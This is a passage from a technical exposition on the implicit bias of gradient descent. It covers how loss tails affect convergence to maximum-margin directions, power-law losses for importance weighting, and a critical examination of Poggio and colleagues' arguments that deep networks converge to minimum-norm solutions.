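Nacson and colleagues had studied gradient descent directly and found a similar boundary. They write −ℓ′(u) = e^(−f(u)) and require f to grow faster than log u, so the gradient weight falls faster than every power of u. The loss must also be convex for large u, and its tail must not oscillate. Their theorem covers linear networks of any depth, but it assumes that the loss goes to zero and that the weights and gradients both converge in direction. For a single linear layer with a convex loss, Rosset's test and the theorem of Ji and colleagues together remove the need to assume convergence.

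When the loss has a power-law tail, the direction still converges, but Ji and colleagues showed that its margin can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. Their dataset has n − 1 copies of the input (0.1, 0.1) and one input (0.6, −0.8), all with label +1. The largest normalised margin is 0.136 for every n. With the loss 1/u, the limiting direction has a margin of about 0.079 when n = 100 and 0.0096 when n = 10,000. Each copy has a larger output than the single hard example, but together the copies pull the direction towards themselves. For the loss u^(−b), the margin on this dataset shrinks like n^(−1/(b+1)).

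If the inputs have length at most one, then for any convex loss that decreases to zero and gives a limiting direction, that direction has a margin of at least γ²/(2n) and so still classifies every training example correctly. But a limiting direction need not exist. Ji and colleagues constructed a smooth convex loss that alternates between e^(−u) and 1/u over longer and longer stretches, which makes the direction swing back and forth for ever.

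### Why the exponential tail is a good compromise

Nacson and colleagues compared tails of the form e^(−u^ν), where ν = 1 is the exponential tail, a larger ν gives a faster fall and a smaller ν a slower one. Multiplying the gradient weight by u^(1−ν)/ν makes the flow solvable. In the three-input example, w₁ is then about (log 2t)^(1/ν) and w₂ about (log t)^(1/ν), which gives these angles from the minimum-norm direction:

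| Main factor in the gradient weight | t = 10³ | t = 10⁶ | t = 10¹² | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e^(−u²) | 1.4° | 0.7° | 0.4° | 0° |
| e^(−u) | 2.7° | 1.4° | 0.7° | 0° |
| e^(−√u) | 5.4° | 2.8° | 1.4° | 0° |
| 1/u² (loss 1/u) | 6.6° | 6.6° | 6.6° | 6.6° |

Here the error is proportional to 1/(ν log t), so it is smallest for the fastest tail. But a faster tail also slows the growth of the weights, so the starting point matters for longer. With a single input (1, 0), training never changes w₂, and w₁ grows like (log t)^(1/ν). If w₂ starts at 1, the direction of w at t = 10¹² is about 2° from its limit under the exponential tail and 11° under e^(−u²).

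A general dataset can have both kinds of error. For ν above 1, the error from the start can dominate, and the guaranteed rate is only 1/(log t)^(1/ν). For ν between 1/4 and 1, Nacson and colleagues proved that the margin gap shrinks like 1/log t, but with a worse constant than for ν = 1. The exponential tail therefore has the best guarantee in this family for a fixed step size, although a faster tail can do better on particular data.

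Changing the step size has a much larger effect. Dividing the gradient by its length changes the speed of gradient flow but not its path. In the three-input example under the exponential loss, the direction comes within 0.1° of the diagonal when the norm reaches about 281, so a flow at unit speed needs about 281 units of time instead of 10⁸⁶. With finite steps, Nacson and colleagues divide the gradient by the loss, which stays within a constant factor of the gradient's length, and use steps of size 1/√(t + 1). The norm then grows like √t instead of log t, so the margin converges faster.

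They also tried normalised steps on nonlinear networks, which their theorem does not cover. On MNIST, a two-layer ReLU network reached a test error of 1.4%, against 1.91% with ordinary gradient descent. On CIFAR-10, a 28-layer convolutional network reached 6.93%, against 9.90%. The normalised version also lowered the MNIST training loss much further, so these comparisons do not establish whether a larger margin caused the improvement. Both methods used the whole training set for each step. The same CIFAR-10 network reached 4.45% with stochastic gradient descent, momentum (which carries over part of the previous step) and weight decay.

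### Choosing a power law on purpose

The maximum-margin direction does not depend on how often each input occurs, so it discards information that is sometimes useful. Importance weighting is a standard method for correcting a difference between the mix of examples in training and the mix at test time. It multiplies the loss on each example by a factor q, the probability of such an example at test time divided by its probability in training. A factor of 2 has the same effect as counting the example twice, as with (1, 0) above.

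Under the exponential loss, this factor does not affect the limiting direction. It only shifts the example's output by a constant, since q·e^(−u) = e^(−(u − log q)). Earlier experiments had found that importance weights made little difference to overparametrised networks trained without regularisation, and some researchers suspected that importance weighting could not work for interpolating solutions at all. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) argues that the weights have so little effect because of the loss's exponential tail.

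They replace the tail with a power law, 1/(u − (β − 1))^α for u above a threshold β, and allow any convex decreasing piece below β that joins it smoothly. For a linear classifier on separable data, the direction then converges to the unit vector θ that minimises

Σᵢ qᵢ/(zᵢ·θ)^α

among those that separate the data. The limit does not depend on the start, on β or on the piece below β, but it does depend on the factors qᵢ. Raising an example's factor tends to raise its output.

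Wang and colleagues then studied two classes that are equally common at test time, but the majority class has τ times as many training examples as the minority. The inputs of each class scatter around a centre, the two centres are perpendicular, and the dimension d is much larger than the number of training examples n. With α = 1 and a factor of about τ³ on the minority examples, the test error is at most exp(−c(n/τ)‖μ‖⁴/d), where ‖μ‖ is the length of each centre and c is a constant. In the same setting, the maximum-margin classifier has a test error of at least 1/8 when τ is large.

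The usual factor would be τ, but a rough calculation explains the cube. Inputs in such a high dimension are nearly perpendicular, so the output on an example is roughly proportional to its coefficient in the final weights. Under the loss 1/u, that coefficient is also proportional to q divided by the square of the output, so the cube of the coefficient is roughly proportional to q. A factor of τ³ therefore gives each minority example τ times the coefficient of a majority example, so the two classes contribute equally. In simulations with 100 examples in a million dimensions, τ³ gave the lowest error at every imbalance tested, while τ did well only when the imbalance was small.

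Wang and colleagues also trained neural networks on an imbalanced two-class version of CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, a set of face photographs in which some features are misleadingly correlated with the label. With importance weights, the power-law loss gave up to 9% higher test accuracy than cross-entropy. The theorem about the limiting direction does not apply to these networks because they are nonlinear, but the results agree with what it would suggest. The results also show that maximising the margin on the training data can be the wrong goal when the test data have a different mix of examples.

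## The first argument for deep networks: linearise the flow near its resting point

The proofs for linear classifiers require outputs that are linear in the weights, and a deep network's outputs are not. Tomaso Poggio's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to get round this with a classical idea from differential equations, that a nonlinear flow usually behaves like a linear one close to a resting point. The group first made the argument in *Theory of Deep Learning III* (December 2017) and gave its fullest form in *Theory IIIb* (Poggio, Liao and colleagues, 2018).

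The first premise is that, near a resting point, a deep network's flow is equivalent to its linearisation. The second is that, under an exponential-type loss, the linearised system converges to a minimum-norm solution from any starting point. The group concluded that the deep network also converges to one, at least locally.

### Equilibria and equivalent flows

An equilibrium of gradient flow is a point w* where ∇L(w*) = 0, so weights that start there stay there. The Hessian H is the matrix of the loss's second partial derivatives at w*, and it measures how the loss curves in each direction. For a small displacement δ = w − w*, the gradient is approximately Hδ, which gives the linearised flow

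dδ/dt = −Hδ

Since H is symmetric, we can split δ into perpendicular parts along its eigenvectors. The part along an eigenvector with eigenvalue s is proportional to e^(−st), so it shrinks if s is positive, grows if s is negative and stays constant if s is zero. The equilibrium is called hyperbolic if no eigenvalue is zero.

Two flows are topologically conjugate if some continuous map g, with a continuous inverse, carries the paths of one onto the paths of the other with the same timing. If φₜ(x) and ψₜ(x) are the points that the two flows reach from x after time t, this means

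g(φₜ(x)) = ψₜ(g(x))

According to the Hartman-Grobman theorem, a smooth flow is topologically conjugate to its linearisation in some neighbourhood of a hyperbolic equilibrium. The theorem does not give the size of the neighbourhood.

### Three obstacles and a small penalty

Under the square loss, the equilibria of an overparametrised network are not hyperbolic. At an exact fit, the Hessian is the sum over the n examples of ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ, where the gradient is with respect to the weights. Its rank is at most n, so with d weights at least d − n eigenvalues are zero. The loss is therefore shaped like a valley with curved walls and a flat floor. The first version of *Theory of Deep Learning III* relied on this shape alone, and conceded that flows with zero eigenvalues are generally not structurally stable, so a tiny change to the equation can alter their behaviour qualitatively.

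Under the exponential loss, the flow has no finite equilibrium once the network separates the data. ReLUs cause a third problem, because the theorem requires a smooth flow and their derivative jumps at zero.

The January 2018 version of *Theory of Deep Learning III* added a small penalty on the squared norm, which turns the flat floor into a shallow bowl. In *Theory IIIb*, the same penalty makes the equilibrium finite. With a single weight and the loss e^(−w) + (λ/2)w², the equilibrium satisfies we^w = 1/λ, so it is about 11.4 for λ = 10⁻⁶ and goes to infinity as λ goes to zero. To remove the ReLU's kink, the group replaced each ReLU with a polynomial of degree 10, and found that the new networks performed much like the originals on CIFAR-10.

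Poggio and colleagues then stated their main theorem. If a network trained with the exponential loss separates the data, its flow near the asymptotic equilibrium is topologically equivalent to the linearised flow, and each layer's weight matrix converges to the local minimum-norm solution. They excluded the square loss because, under it, even a linear model keeps the part of its initial weights in the flat directions. In the appendix, they present the statement about normalised weight matrices as a conjecture, and *Theory of Deep Learning III* describes its standard as the "formal rigor of a physicist".

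The penalty does not always produce a hyperbolic equilibrium, although the theorem's proof assumes that it does. Consider a network with two hidden ReLUs and output u₁ReLU(v₁x) + u₂ReLU(v₂x), trained on one example with x = 1 and label +1. While v₁ and v₂ are positive, the output is f = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂. Setting the gradient of e^(−f) + (λ/2)‖w‖² to zero gives

λuⱼ = vⱼe^(−f) and λvⱼ = uⱼe^(−f) for j = 1, 2

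For λ below 1, every solution with positive weights has uⱼ = vⱼ and u₁² + u₂² = log(1/λ). These solutions form an arc, because u₁² and u₂² can vary without changing the output or the norm as long as their sum stays fixed. The Hessian has a zero eigenvalue along the arc, so the Hartman-Grobman theorem does not apply for any such λ.

### Conjugacy does not preserve length or direction

Even at a hyperbolic equilibrium, the conclusion does not follow. Two linear flows with hyperbolic equilibria are conjugate whenever they have the same number of stable directions and the same number of unstable ones. As Poggio and colleagues put it, "only the signs of eigenvalues have to match". Compare

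- dx/dt = −x, dy/dt = −y
- dx/dt = −x, dy/dt = −100y

The map (x, y) ↦ (x, sign(y)|y|¹⁰⁰) carries the first flow onto the second. Starting from (1, 1), the first flow moves along the diagonal to the origin, while the second reaches about (0.905, 0.00005) by t = 0.1 and then approaches the origin almost exactly along the x-axis.

The map does not preserve the order of lengths either. It leaves (0.8, 0) where it is but sends the longer vector (0, 0.9) to about (0, 0.00003). A minimum-norm solution is defined as the shortest solution, so a conjugacy cannot carry that property from one system to another. The conjugacies that Poggio and colleagues construct between deep nonlinear and deep linear networks are power functions of the same kind.

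A stronger notion, differentiable conjugacy, requires the map and its inverse to be differentiable, which forces the eigenvalues to match. Poggio and colleagues derived it for the square loss by matching the deep network's Hessian to that of a linear model whose inputs are the gradients ∇f(xᵢ). For the exponential loss, they left open whether a deep linear network could match the eigenvalues. They therefore established the stronger equivalence only for the square loss, to which they do not extend the minimum-norm conclusion.

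Even an exact match between the linearised flows would not show that training reaches the minimum-norm solution. Suppose a model with one weight has output w² + 2w on its only example, whose label is 3. The exact fits are w = 1 and w = −3. Under the square loss, the Hessian at a fit is (2w + 2)², which is 16 at both, so the two linearised flows are identical. Gradient flow from 0 ends at 1, the minimum-norm solution, but from −4 it ends at −3. A linearised flow always returns to the equilibrium around which it was computed, so it cannot be used to tell whether another fit has a smaller norm.

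### A linear flow is not a linear classifier

The second premise has a separate problem, because the argument uses "linear" in two senses. A model that is linear in its weights has a linear gradient flow under the square loss, but under the exponential loss a linear classifier has a nonlinear flow, and its weights grow for ever. The Hartman-Grobman theorem compares the deep network with the linear flow dδ/dt = −Hδ, which decays to a point, whereas the theorem of Soudry and colleagues is about the linear classifier.

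One could instead linearise the network's output around some weights w₀. The result is a linear classifier with inputs ∇f(xᵢ), so the maximum-margin theorem applies. However, the theorem describes what happens as the weights go to infinity, while the approximation is accurate only near w₀.

Linearising the flow can give the wrong limiting direction, even in a network with one hidden unit. Let the network's output on a single example, labelled +1, be uv. Around (u, v) = (3, 1) the linearised output is u + 3v − 3, so gradient flow on the linearised model always moves the weights in the direction (1, 3). Gradient flow on the real network conserves u² − v² = 8 while both weights grow, so the direction of (u, v) tends to the diagonal u = v, which is 26.6° away from (1, 3). The smallest-norm weights with uv ≥ 1 also lie on this diagonal.

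Linearising later in training gives a better prediction, and linearising along the limiting direction gives that direction back. The KKT conditions express this self-consistency, but in a deep network, points other than the minimum-norm solution can also satisfy them. Poggio and colleagues note that their minimum norm is in terms of "new local parameters", which may differ from the original weights.

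### The penalty and the time limit

In this argument, training time goes to infinity with a fixed penalty, and only then does λ go to zero. Training without a penalty has λ = 0 from the start and can end at different weights. In the earlier least-squares example that started from (2, 0), the flow without a penalty never changes the part of the weights perpendicular to the input, so it ends at (2.6, 1.2). With the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², this part decays to zero like e^(−λt), so sending λ to zero afterwards gives the minimum-norm solution (1, 2).

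With λ = 0.001, the flow fits the example almost exactly within a few units of time, but 99% of the perpendicular part remains at t = 10, and half of it at t = 693. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) proved that the same two stages occur whenever the flow without a penalty stays bounded and the critical points around its limit form a smooth set of local minima. Over any fixed time, the penalised flow tends to the unpenalised one as λ goes to zero. At times of order 1/λ, it drifts along that set of minima towards smaller norms. They link this to grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to predict well only much later, and observe that grokking occurs when the limits λ → 0 and t → ∞ cannot be exchanged. Their theorem covers many regression problems but not separable classification, where the weights grow without bound.

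Keeping the penalty on throughout does not guarantee the minimum norm either. Let w_λ be a global minimiser of L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖², and let v be any exact fit, with L(v) = 0. Then

L(w_λ) + (λ/2)‖w_λ‖² ≤ (λ/2)‖v‖²

so w_λ is never longer than v, and its loss goes to zero with λ. Every limit of w_λ is therefore a minimum-norm solution. But the inequality depends on w_λ being a *global* minimiser, and gradient flow may stop at a local one. In the example with output w² + 2w, the flow from −4 ends near −3 for every small λ. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same qualification, and guarantees the minimum-norm limit only for networks above a certain width.

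For a linear classifier under the exponential loss, the two orders of limits give the same direction, but separate theorems establish this, and they use the linearity of the outputs. Poggio and colleagues argued that the flow for deep networks also remains qualitatively the same as λ goes to zero. However, the equilibrium loses its hyperbolicity in the limit. In the one-weight example above, the Hessian at the equilibrium is λ(1 + w), which goes to zero as λ goes to zero and w goes to infinity. *Theory III* (Banburski, Liao and colleagues, 2019), a later paper from the same group, states that under the exponential loss every eigenvalue of the Hessian is zero at the minimum at infinity.

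### Perturbing a trained network and training it again

The group tested part of the argument by pushing a trained network's weights away from the solution. If the loss near a solution is a valley, further training should undo a small random push up the walls but not a push along the floor. After repeated pushes and retraining, the training error should therefore still be zero, but the weights should have taken a random walk along the floor, with their displacement growing like √m in the number of pushes m.

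In *Theory of Deep Learning III*, Poggio and colleagues trained a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with full gradient descent, the cross-entropy loss and no explicit regularisation. The network classified every training image correctly after about 1,800 epochs. They then added Gaussian noise to each layer every 100 epochs, with a standard deviation one quarter that of the layer's weights. The training loss returned to its original level each time, but the norm of the weights and the test loss kept rising. They report that they stopped adding noise after 7,500 epochs. They also ran a control without noise, because cross-entropy makes the weights grow anyway, though more slowly.

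They compared this with a linear model, a degree-30 polynomial fitted to nine points on a sine curve under the square loss. In one version they added noise with standard deviation 0.6 to every coefficient 62 times. The polynomial has 31 coefficients, so nine points leave 22 directions free, and the predicted displacement is √(62 × 22 × 0.36), or about 22. Here too the norm grew with repeated perturbation, and they concluded that the deep network behaved like the linear model.

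The experiments support the picture of a valley in which many nearby weights fit the data and gradient descent returns to them. They do not show that it returns to the fit with the smallest norm, and each round of retraining ended at larger weights. The linear theory predicts this for the square loss. For cross-entropy, it predicts that a push's effect on the direction of the weights should eventually fade, but in linear models this happens only logarithmically, so 100 epochs would be far too short to see it.

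The rise in test loss is also hard to interpret, because growing weights alone can cause it, as in linear classifiers. The CIFAR-10 networks also used batch normalisation, so multiplying the weights of a layer just before a normalisation step by a constant has almost no effect on the network's output. The norm of those weights is therefore a poor measure of the function's complexity.

In 2019 the group replaced this argument with one that follows the norm and direction of the weights through separate equations. Banburski and colleagues write that it seems difficult to establish whether the critical points for nonlinear multilayer networks are hyperbolic, as the Hartman-Grobman theorem requires. They also accept that the minimum-norm solution reached by training can depend on the initial weights and may not be the best one.

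## The second argument: separate equations for norm and direction

Poggio's group replaced the linearised flow with separate equations for the norm and the direction of each layer, because only the direction affects the predicted labels. Banburski and colleagues released the first version of *Theory III* in June 2018 and later rewrote it. Poggio and colleagues published a short version of the argument in *Nature Communications* in 2020.

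### Splitting each layer into a length and a direction

Take a ReLU network with K layers and no biases. Treat the weight matrix of layer k as one long vector and write

Wₖ = ρₖVₖ, where ‖Vₖ‖ = 1

A ReLU multiplies its output by c when its input is multiplied by a positive number c. Every ρₖ can therefore move to the front of the network, which gives

f(x; W) = ρ f(x; V)

where ρ is the product of all the ρₖ. Let mᵢ = yᵢ f(xᵢ; V) be the output on example i, times its label, when every layer has norm one. The exponential loss is then Σᵢ exp(−ρmᵢ), and the smallest mᵢ is the margin of the network with unit-norm layers. If all the layers have equal norms, this is the normalised margin times a constant that depends only on K.

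Multiplying layer k alone by c multiplies the output by c. Differentiating with respect to c at c = 1 gives

Wₖ · ∂f/∂Wₖ = f(x; W)

for every layer. Now consider how a moving vector changes. Its length grows at a rate equal to the component of its velocity along its direction, and the rest of the velocity, divided by the length, turns the direction:

dρₖ/dt = Vₖ · dWₖ/dt

dVₖ/dt = (1/ρₖ)(I − VₖVₖᵀ) dWₖ/dt

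Substituting gradient flow for dWₖ/dt and using the two homogeneity facts gives the equations of Banburski and colleagues:

dρₖ/dt = (ρ/ρₖ) Σᵢ e^(−ρmᵢ) mᵢ

dVₖ/dt = (ρ/ρₖ²) Σᵢ e^(−ρmᵢ) (∇ₖmᵢ − mᵢVₖ)

Here ∇ₖmᵢ is the gradient of mᵢ with respect to Vₖ. The equations are exact for gradient flow, except at the kinks of the ReLUs. Once the network separates the data, every mᵢ is positive, so every layer's norm keeps growing. For finite steps the equations are only approximate, and Banburski and colleagues leave a careful analysis of that case to others.

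### The projection and the hidden constraint

The matrix I − VₖVₖᵀ is a projection that removes the part of a vector that lies along Vₖ. If V = (0.6, 0.8) and the velocity is (1, 0), the part along V is 0.6V, and the projection leaves (0.64, −0.48), which is perpendicular to V. Engineers add this matrix to algorithms that minimise a function over unit vectors, to keep the vector's length fixed. In ordinary gradient flow, it arises from the change of variables. The 2018 abstract calls this form of norm control "kind of hidden".

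However, the same projection appears for any smooth path of non-zero weights, even under gradient ascent, which makes the loss worse, because a vector divided by its own length always has length one. The projection alone therefore can't explain why training tends to produce simple functions. Poggio and colleagues nearly say this when they write that complexity control is "implicit in defining the normalized weights" as the variables of interest. Any bias toward simple functions has to come from the sum in the second equation, which determines where Vₖ turns.

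The match between ordinary training and constrained training also depends on using the L2 norm. Banburski and colleagues derived the equations for other norms, such as the sum of the weights' absolute values, and found that dividing the weights by such a norm afterwards gives a different flow from enforcing it during training. Only the L2 constraint gives a matching flow, because gradient descent follows the steepest direction as measured by the L2 norm.

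### Weight normalisation turns the direction faster

Some training methods separate length and direction explicitly. Salimans and Kingma (2016), in *Weight Normalization*, wrote a weight vector as w = g v/‖v‖ and ran gradient descent on g and v instead of w, which made training faster. Under gradient flow the length of v never changes, so if v starts with length one and g is positive, g is the norm ρ and v is the direction. Let F = −∂L/∂w and P = I − vvᵀ. For a single weight vector, gradient flow on w and gradient flow on g and v compare as follows.

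| | Norm | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient flow | dρ/dt = v·F | dv/dt = (1/ρ) P F |
| Weight normalisation | dρ/dt = v·F | dv/dt = ρ P F |

The direction equations differ by a factor of ρ². At any given norm, both have the same resting directions, those where P F = 0, but weight normalisation approaches them faster as the weights grow.

For a linear classifier trained on one example, Banburski and colleagues estimated that the error in direction falls like 1/log t under ordinary gradient flow and like t^(−½ log t) under weight normalisation. At t = 10³ these expressions are about 0.14 and 4 × 10⁻¹¹. Their simulations on a single example from Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, agreed with both rates. When they used all the training examples, both fits got worse, and 1/log t fit the weight normalisation results much better than the faster rate did.

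The earlier example with input (1, 0) counted twice and (0, 1) once suggests why. With the norm ρ held at 10.3, the direction with the lowest exponential loss is 2.4° from the diagonal, and this gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/ρ. Weight normalisation can keep the weights close to the lowest-loss direction as it moves, but cannot make that direction reach the diagonal sooner. Ordinary gradient flow is only slightly further from the diagonal, at 2.7° for the same norm.

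Two methods with the same resting directions may still end at different weights. The usual form of weight normalisation treats each neuron's incoming weights separately, so the relative norms of the neurons also matter. Morwani and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent for Weight Normalized Smooth Homogeneous Neural Nets*, point out that the known results on the margin and on how fast the loss falls carry over to this method, but the result that the limit is a KKT point does not.

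They also studied a variant that writes each neuron's norm as e^α and trains α. This multiplies each neuron's velocity under ordinary gradient flow by the square of that neuron's norm, so large neurons grow disproportionately fast. For example, if the output is 2w₁ + w₂, with each weight in its own neuron, ordinary gradient flow from (1, 1) adds multiples of (2, 1) and approaches that direction, which has the largest normalised margin. In the variant, 1/w₁ falls twice as fast as 1/w₂. As 1/w₁ falls from 1 to 0, 1/w₂ falls only from 1 to ½, so w₁ goes to infinity while w₂ stays below 2, and the direction tends to (1, 0).

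Morwani and Ramaswamy saw this behaviour in a toy network trained on the input (2, 1), where the weights went along one axis or the other. They also trained a ReLU network with 20 hidden neurons on XOR, a small classification problem that needs at least four hidden neurons. The variant ended up using exactly four, while ordinary training used all 20.

### The layers' squared norms grow at the same rate

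Multiplying the norm equation by 2ρₖ gives

d(ρₖ²)/dt = 2ρ Σᵢ e^(−ρmᵢ) mᵢ

The right side is the same for every layer, so the difference between two layers' squared norms never changes. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, had already proved this for any differentiable loss. The result requires only that Wₖ · ∂f/∂Wₖ be the same for every layer, so it doesn't depend on the exponential loss.

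They also proved a finer version, that for each hidden neuron, the squared norm of the incoming weights minus that of the outgoing weights stays constant. For convolutional networks, which reuse the same weights at many positions in an image, they proved the version for whole layers. These differences can drift when gradient descent takes finite steps. Du and colleagues bounded the drift for the simpler problem of factoring a matrix into two, with step sizes that shrink over time.

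For a given product of layer norms, the total squared norm is smallest when the norms are equal. For example, two layers with norms 2 and 2 have a total squared norm of 8, while layers with norms 1 and 4 have the same product but a total of 17. In general, K layers whose norms have product ρ have a total squared norm of at least Kρ^(2/K), with equality only when all the norms are equal.

If the weights start small, the layers start nearly balanced and remain so. Under the exponential loss, an unbalanced start matters less as the norms grow. Two layers that start with norms 4 and 1 keep a difference of 15 between their squared norms, so when the smaller norm reaches 10, the larger is about 10.7. If training stops at finite weights, as it can under the square loss, the difference need not become negligible. The same coordinates are still useful in that case, and *Dynamics in Deep Classifiers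 Trained with the Square Loss* combines them with normalisation and weight decay.

Balance is only part of what a minimum-norm solution requires. The layers' norms can be balanced for any set of directions V₁, V₂ and so on, whether the margin is large or small. Balancing them minimises the total norm needed for a given overall scale, but does not affect which function the network computes.

### How fast the norm grows

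The simplest deep example has two layers with one weight each, u and v, output uv, and a single training example with input 1 and label +1. If u and v start equal, they stay equal. Call their common value w, so that the output is w² and

dw/dt = w e^(−w²)

With q = w², this becomes

dq/dt = 2q e^(−q)

Multiplying by e^q gives d(e^q)/dt = 2q. For a linear classifier on the same example, the right side would be the constant 1 and e^q would grow in proportion to t. Here the right side grows slowly with q, so e^q grows slightly faster than t. For large t it is approximately 2t log t, and hence

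q ≈ log t + log log t + log 2

The table compares this network with the linear classifier, both starting from an output of 1.

| Time t | Linear classifier's output | Two-layer output q | Norm of each of the two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 6.9 | 9.8 | 3.1 |
| 10⁶ | 13.8 | 17.3 | 4.2 |
| 10¹² | 27.6 | 31.7 | 5.6 |

Banburski and colleagues found the same pattern for more layers. The product of the norms grows faster than in the linear case, but the norm of each layer grows more slowly. According to Morwani and Ramaswamy, the loss of a network with K homogeneous layers falls like 1/(t (log t)^(2−2/K)). For K = 2 this is 1/(t log t), which agrees with the formula for q.

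### From fixed norms to the largest margin

To connect these equations with the margin, Poggio and colleagues hold ρ fixed and look for stationary directions, where dVₖ/dt = 0 for every layer:

Σᵢ e^(−ρmᵢ) (∇ₖmᵢ − mᵢVₖ) = 0

The unit-norm layers form a closed and bounded set, so the loss has a minimiser V(ρ) on it. V(ρ) is one of the stationary directions, though there may be others. The last step is to let ρ go to infinity.

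This step works for V(ρ), because the earlier comparison of losses along the regularisation path did not need linear outputs. Let γ be the largest possible value of the smallest mᵢ, and let m(V(ρ)) be its value at V(ρ). With n examples and the exponential loss, the comparison gives

m(V(ρ)) ≥ γ − (log n)/ρ

With 50,000 examples and ρ = 1,000, the margin at V(ρ) is within 0.011 of the maximum, and it converges to the maximum as ρ tends to infinity. Rescaling a maximum-margin direction to margin one, with balanced layers, gives a minimum-norm solution in the full sense.

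But V(ρ) is a *global* minimiser at each norm, so it traces a regularisation path, and the argument so far does not connect this path to training. For linear classifiers, Ji and colleagues proved that gradient flow ends in the same direction as the path, but their proof uses convexity, and the loss of a deep network is not convex. Poggio and colleagues write that, for each fixed ρ, the direction converges to a critical point that is "likely to be a minimum".

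### The norm does not wait for the direction

In real training ρ is never fixed, and the same small factors e^(−ρmᵢ) slow down both equations. We can remove these factors by measuring progress in the logarithm of a layer's norm instead of time:

dVₖ/d(log ρₖ) = Σᵢ e^(−ρmᵢ)(∇ₖmᵢ − mᵢVₖ) / Σᵢ e^(−ρmᵢ)mᵢ

For a linear classifier with a single example, the error in direction therefore halves only each time the norm doubles, once training is near the limit. The norm is never nearly constant while the direction converges. Under weight normalisation of whole layers, the right side of the direction equation has an extra factor of ρₖ², so treating the norm as fixed is a better approximation for that method than for ordinary training.

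In a deep network the difference can be enormous. Consider two separate paths from input to output, with

f(x) = u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂

and one example with input (1, 2) and label +1. If the layers (u₁, u₂) and (v₁, v₂) have norm one, using only the first path gives an output of 1 and using only the second gives 2, which is the maximum. Let training start with u₁ = v₁ = 1 and u₂ = v₂ = 0.01, so that almost everything is in the worse path.

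If we hold both layers at norm one, the weights in the second path go from a hundredth of those in the first to a hundred times as large in about 45 units of time. Now let the norms grow. Write a for u₁ = v₁ and b for u₂ = v₂. Then

da/dt = a e^(−f), db/dt = 2b e^(−f)

so b = 0.01a² throughout. The second path catches up only when a = 100, and by then the output is 30,000 and the loss is e^(−30,000). At t = 10¹² the weights in the second path are still only about 6% as large as those in the first. The direction does tend to the one with the largest margin, but no real training run would come anywhere near it.

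### Slowing down is not the same as converging

Even the existence of a limit requires proof. In one version of *Theory III*, Banburski and colleagues argue that the normalised weights converge because the terms driving the direction vanish as t grows. But these terms contain the factors e^(−ρmᵢ), which go to zero as the norm grows, whether or not the direction is close to a stationary one.

The direction can fail to converge even if its speed goes to zero. For example, a point on the unit circle with angle log log t moves at speed 1/(t log t), which goes to zero, but it still goes round the circle infinitely many times. To prove convergence, one has to show that the total distance travelled is finite, or find some other quantity that forces the direction to settle.

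Banburski and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Their main theorem assumes that the normalised weights converge, and they write that "we do not have a proof that the stationary point can be realized". Poggio and colleagues likewise add "if they exist" when they describe the stationary points at fixed norm. Morwani and Ramaswamy note that Ji and Telgarsky proved in 2020, under some regularity conditions, that the direction converges for homogeneous networks trained without normalisation.

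### More than one support vector

*Theory III* also contains a direct argument that the margin increases. Suppose that one example, with normalised output m, has by far the smallest output and contributes almost all of the loss. The direction equation then gives

dm/dt = Σₖ (ρ/ρₖ²) e^(−ρm) (‖∇ₖm‖² − m²)

Homogeneity gives Vₖ · ∇ₖm = m, and since Vₖ has length one, ‖∇ₖm‖ is at least m. So every term is non-negative, and the margin rises until ∇ₖm = mVₖ in every layer. This holds even if ρ is fixed.

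The assumption that a single example dominates fails in a simple linear case. One counterexample has inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), both labelled +1. If only (1, 0) contributed to the gradient, the stationary direction would be (1, 0), which gives the other input an output of zero and so does not separate the data. The direction with the largest margin is the diagonal, where both examples have the same output. There the first example pushes the direction along (½, −½) and the second along (−½, ½). The direction is stationary only because these contributions cancel, so both examples keep a share of the gradient however long training runs.

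Banburski and colleagues use an approximation that gives tied support vectors equal weight. This works for the two inputs above but fails if (1, 0) occurs twice, because three equal weights would pull towards (2, 1), where the examples are no longer tied. In the exact solution, the gap between the two outputs tends to log 2, so each copy of (1, 0) receives half the weight of (0, 1). The argument must therefore allow support vectors to have unequal positive weights, as the KKT conditions do.

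Banburski and colleagues concede that the assumption of a single effective support vector is "often not correct". They also tracked which image had the smallest margin during training. In one binary classification run, the network reached 100% training accuracy in the third epoch, the image with the smallest margin changed three times, and the margin never decreased. In another run, they trained a convolutional network without batch normalisation on 100 images from CIFAR-10. The network separated the images at epoch 200, and one image came to have the smallest margin consistently. When they perturbed the weights and trained further, other images had the smallest margin for a while, but eventually the original image did again.

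These runs support the claim that the margin rises after separation. They are weak evidence that one example dominates, because some image always has the smallest margin, however close the others are. In the linear example with a repeated input, the output at t = 10³ is smallest for (0, 1), at 6.9 compared with 7.6 for (1, 0), yet the two copies of (1, 0) still supply half of the gradient.

### Stationary directions with a smaller margin

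In the two-path network, suppose that u₂ and v₂ start at exactly zero. Their gradients are then also zero, so they never change and the network uses only the first path. All the layers are balanced and the direction is stationary at every norm, but the margin is half the maximum. This stationary direction is a saddle, because if u₂ and v₂ were small and positive instead, the second path would grow relative to the first.

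Banburski and colleagues argue that gradient descent does not usually get stuck at saddles, so the limit is likely to be a minimum of the loss at fixed norm. A random start would avoid exact zeros. But with b starting at 0.01 instead of zero, gradient descent did not escape the saddle until the loss had fallen to e^(−30,000), so this argument gives little information about runs of ordinary length. They also calculate the loss's curvature at the stationary points, but only along Vₖ. Moving along Vₖ changes the layer's norm, which the constraint forbids, so this calculation cannot distinguish a minimum on the set of unit-norm layers from a saddle.

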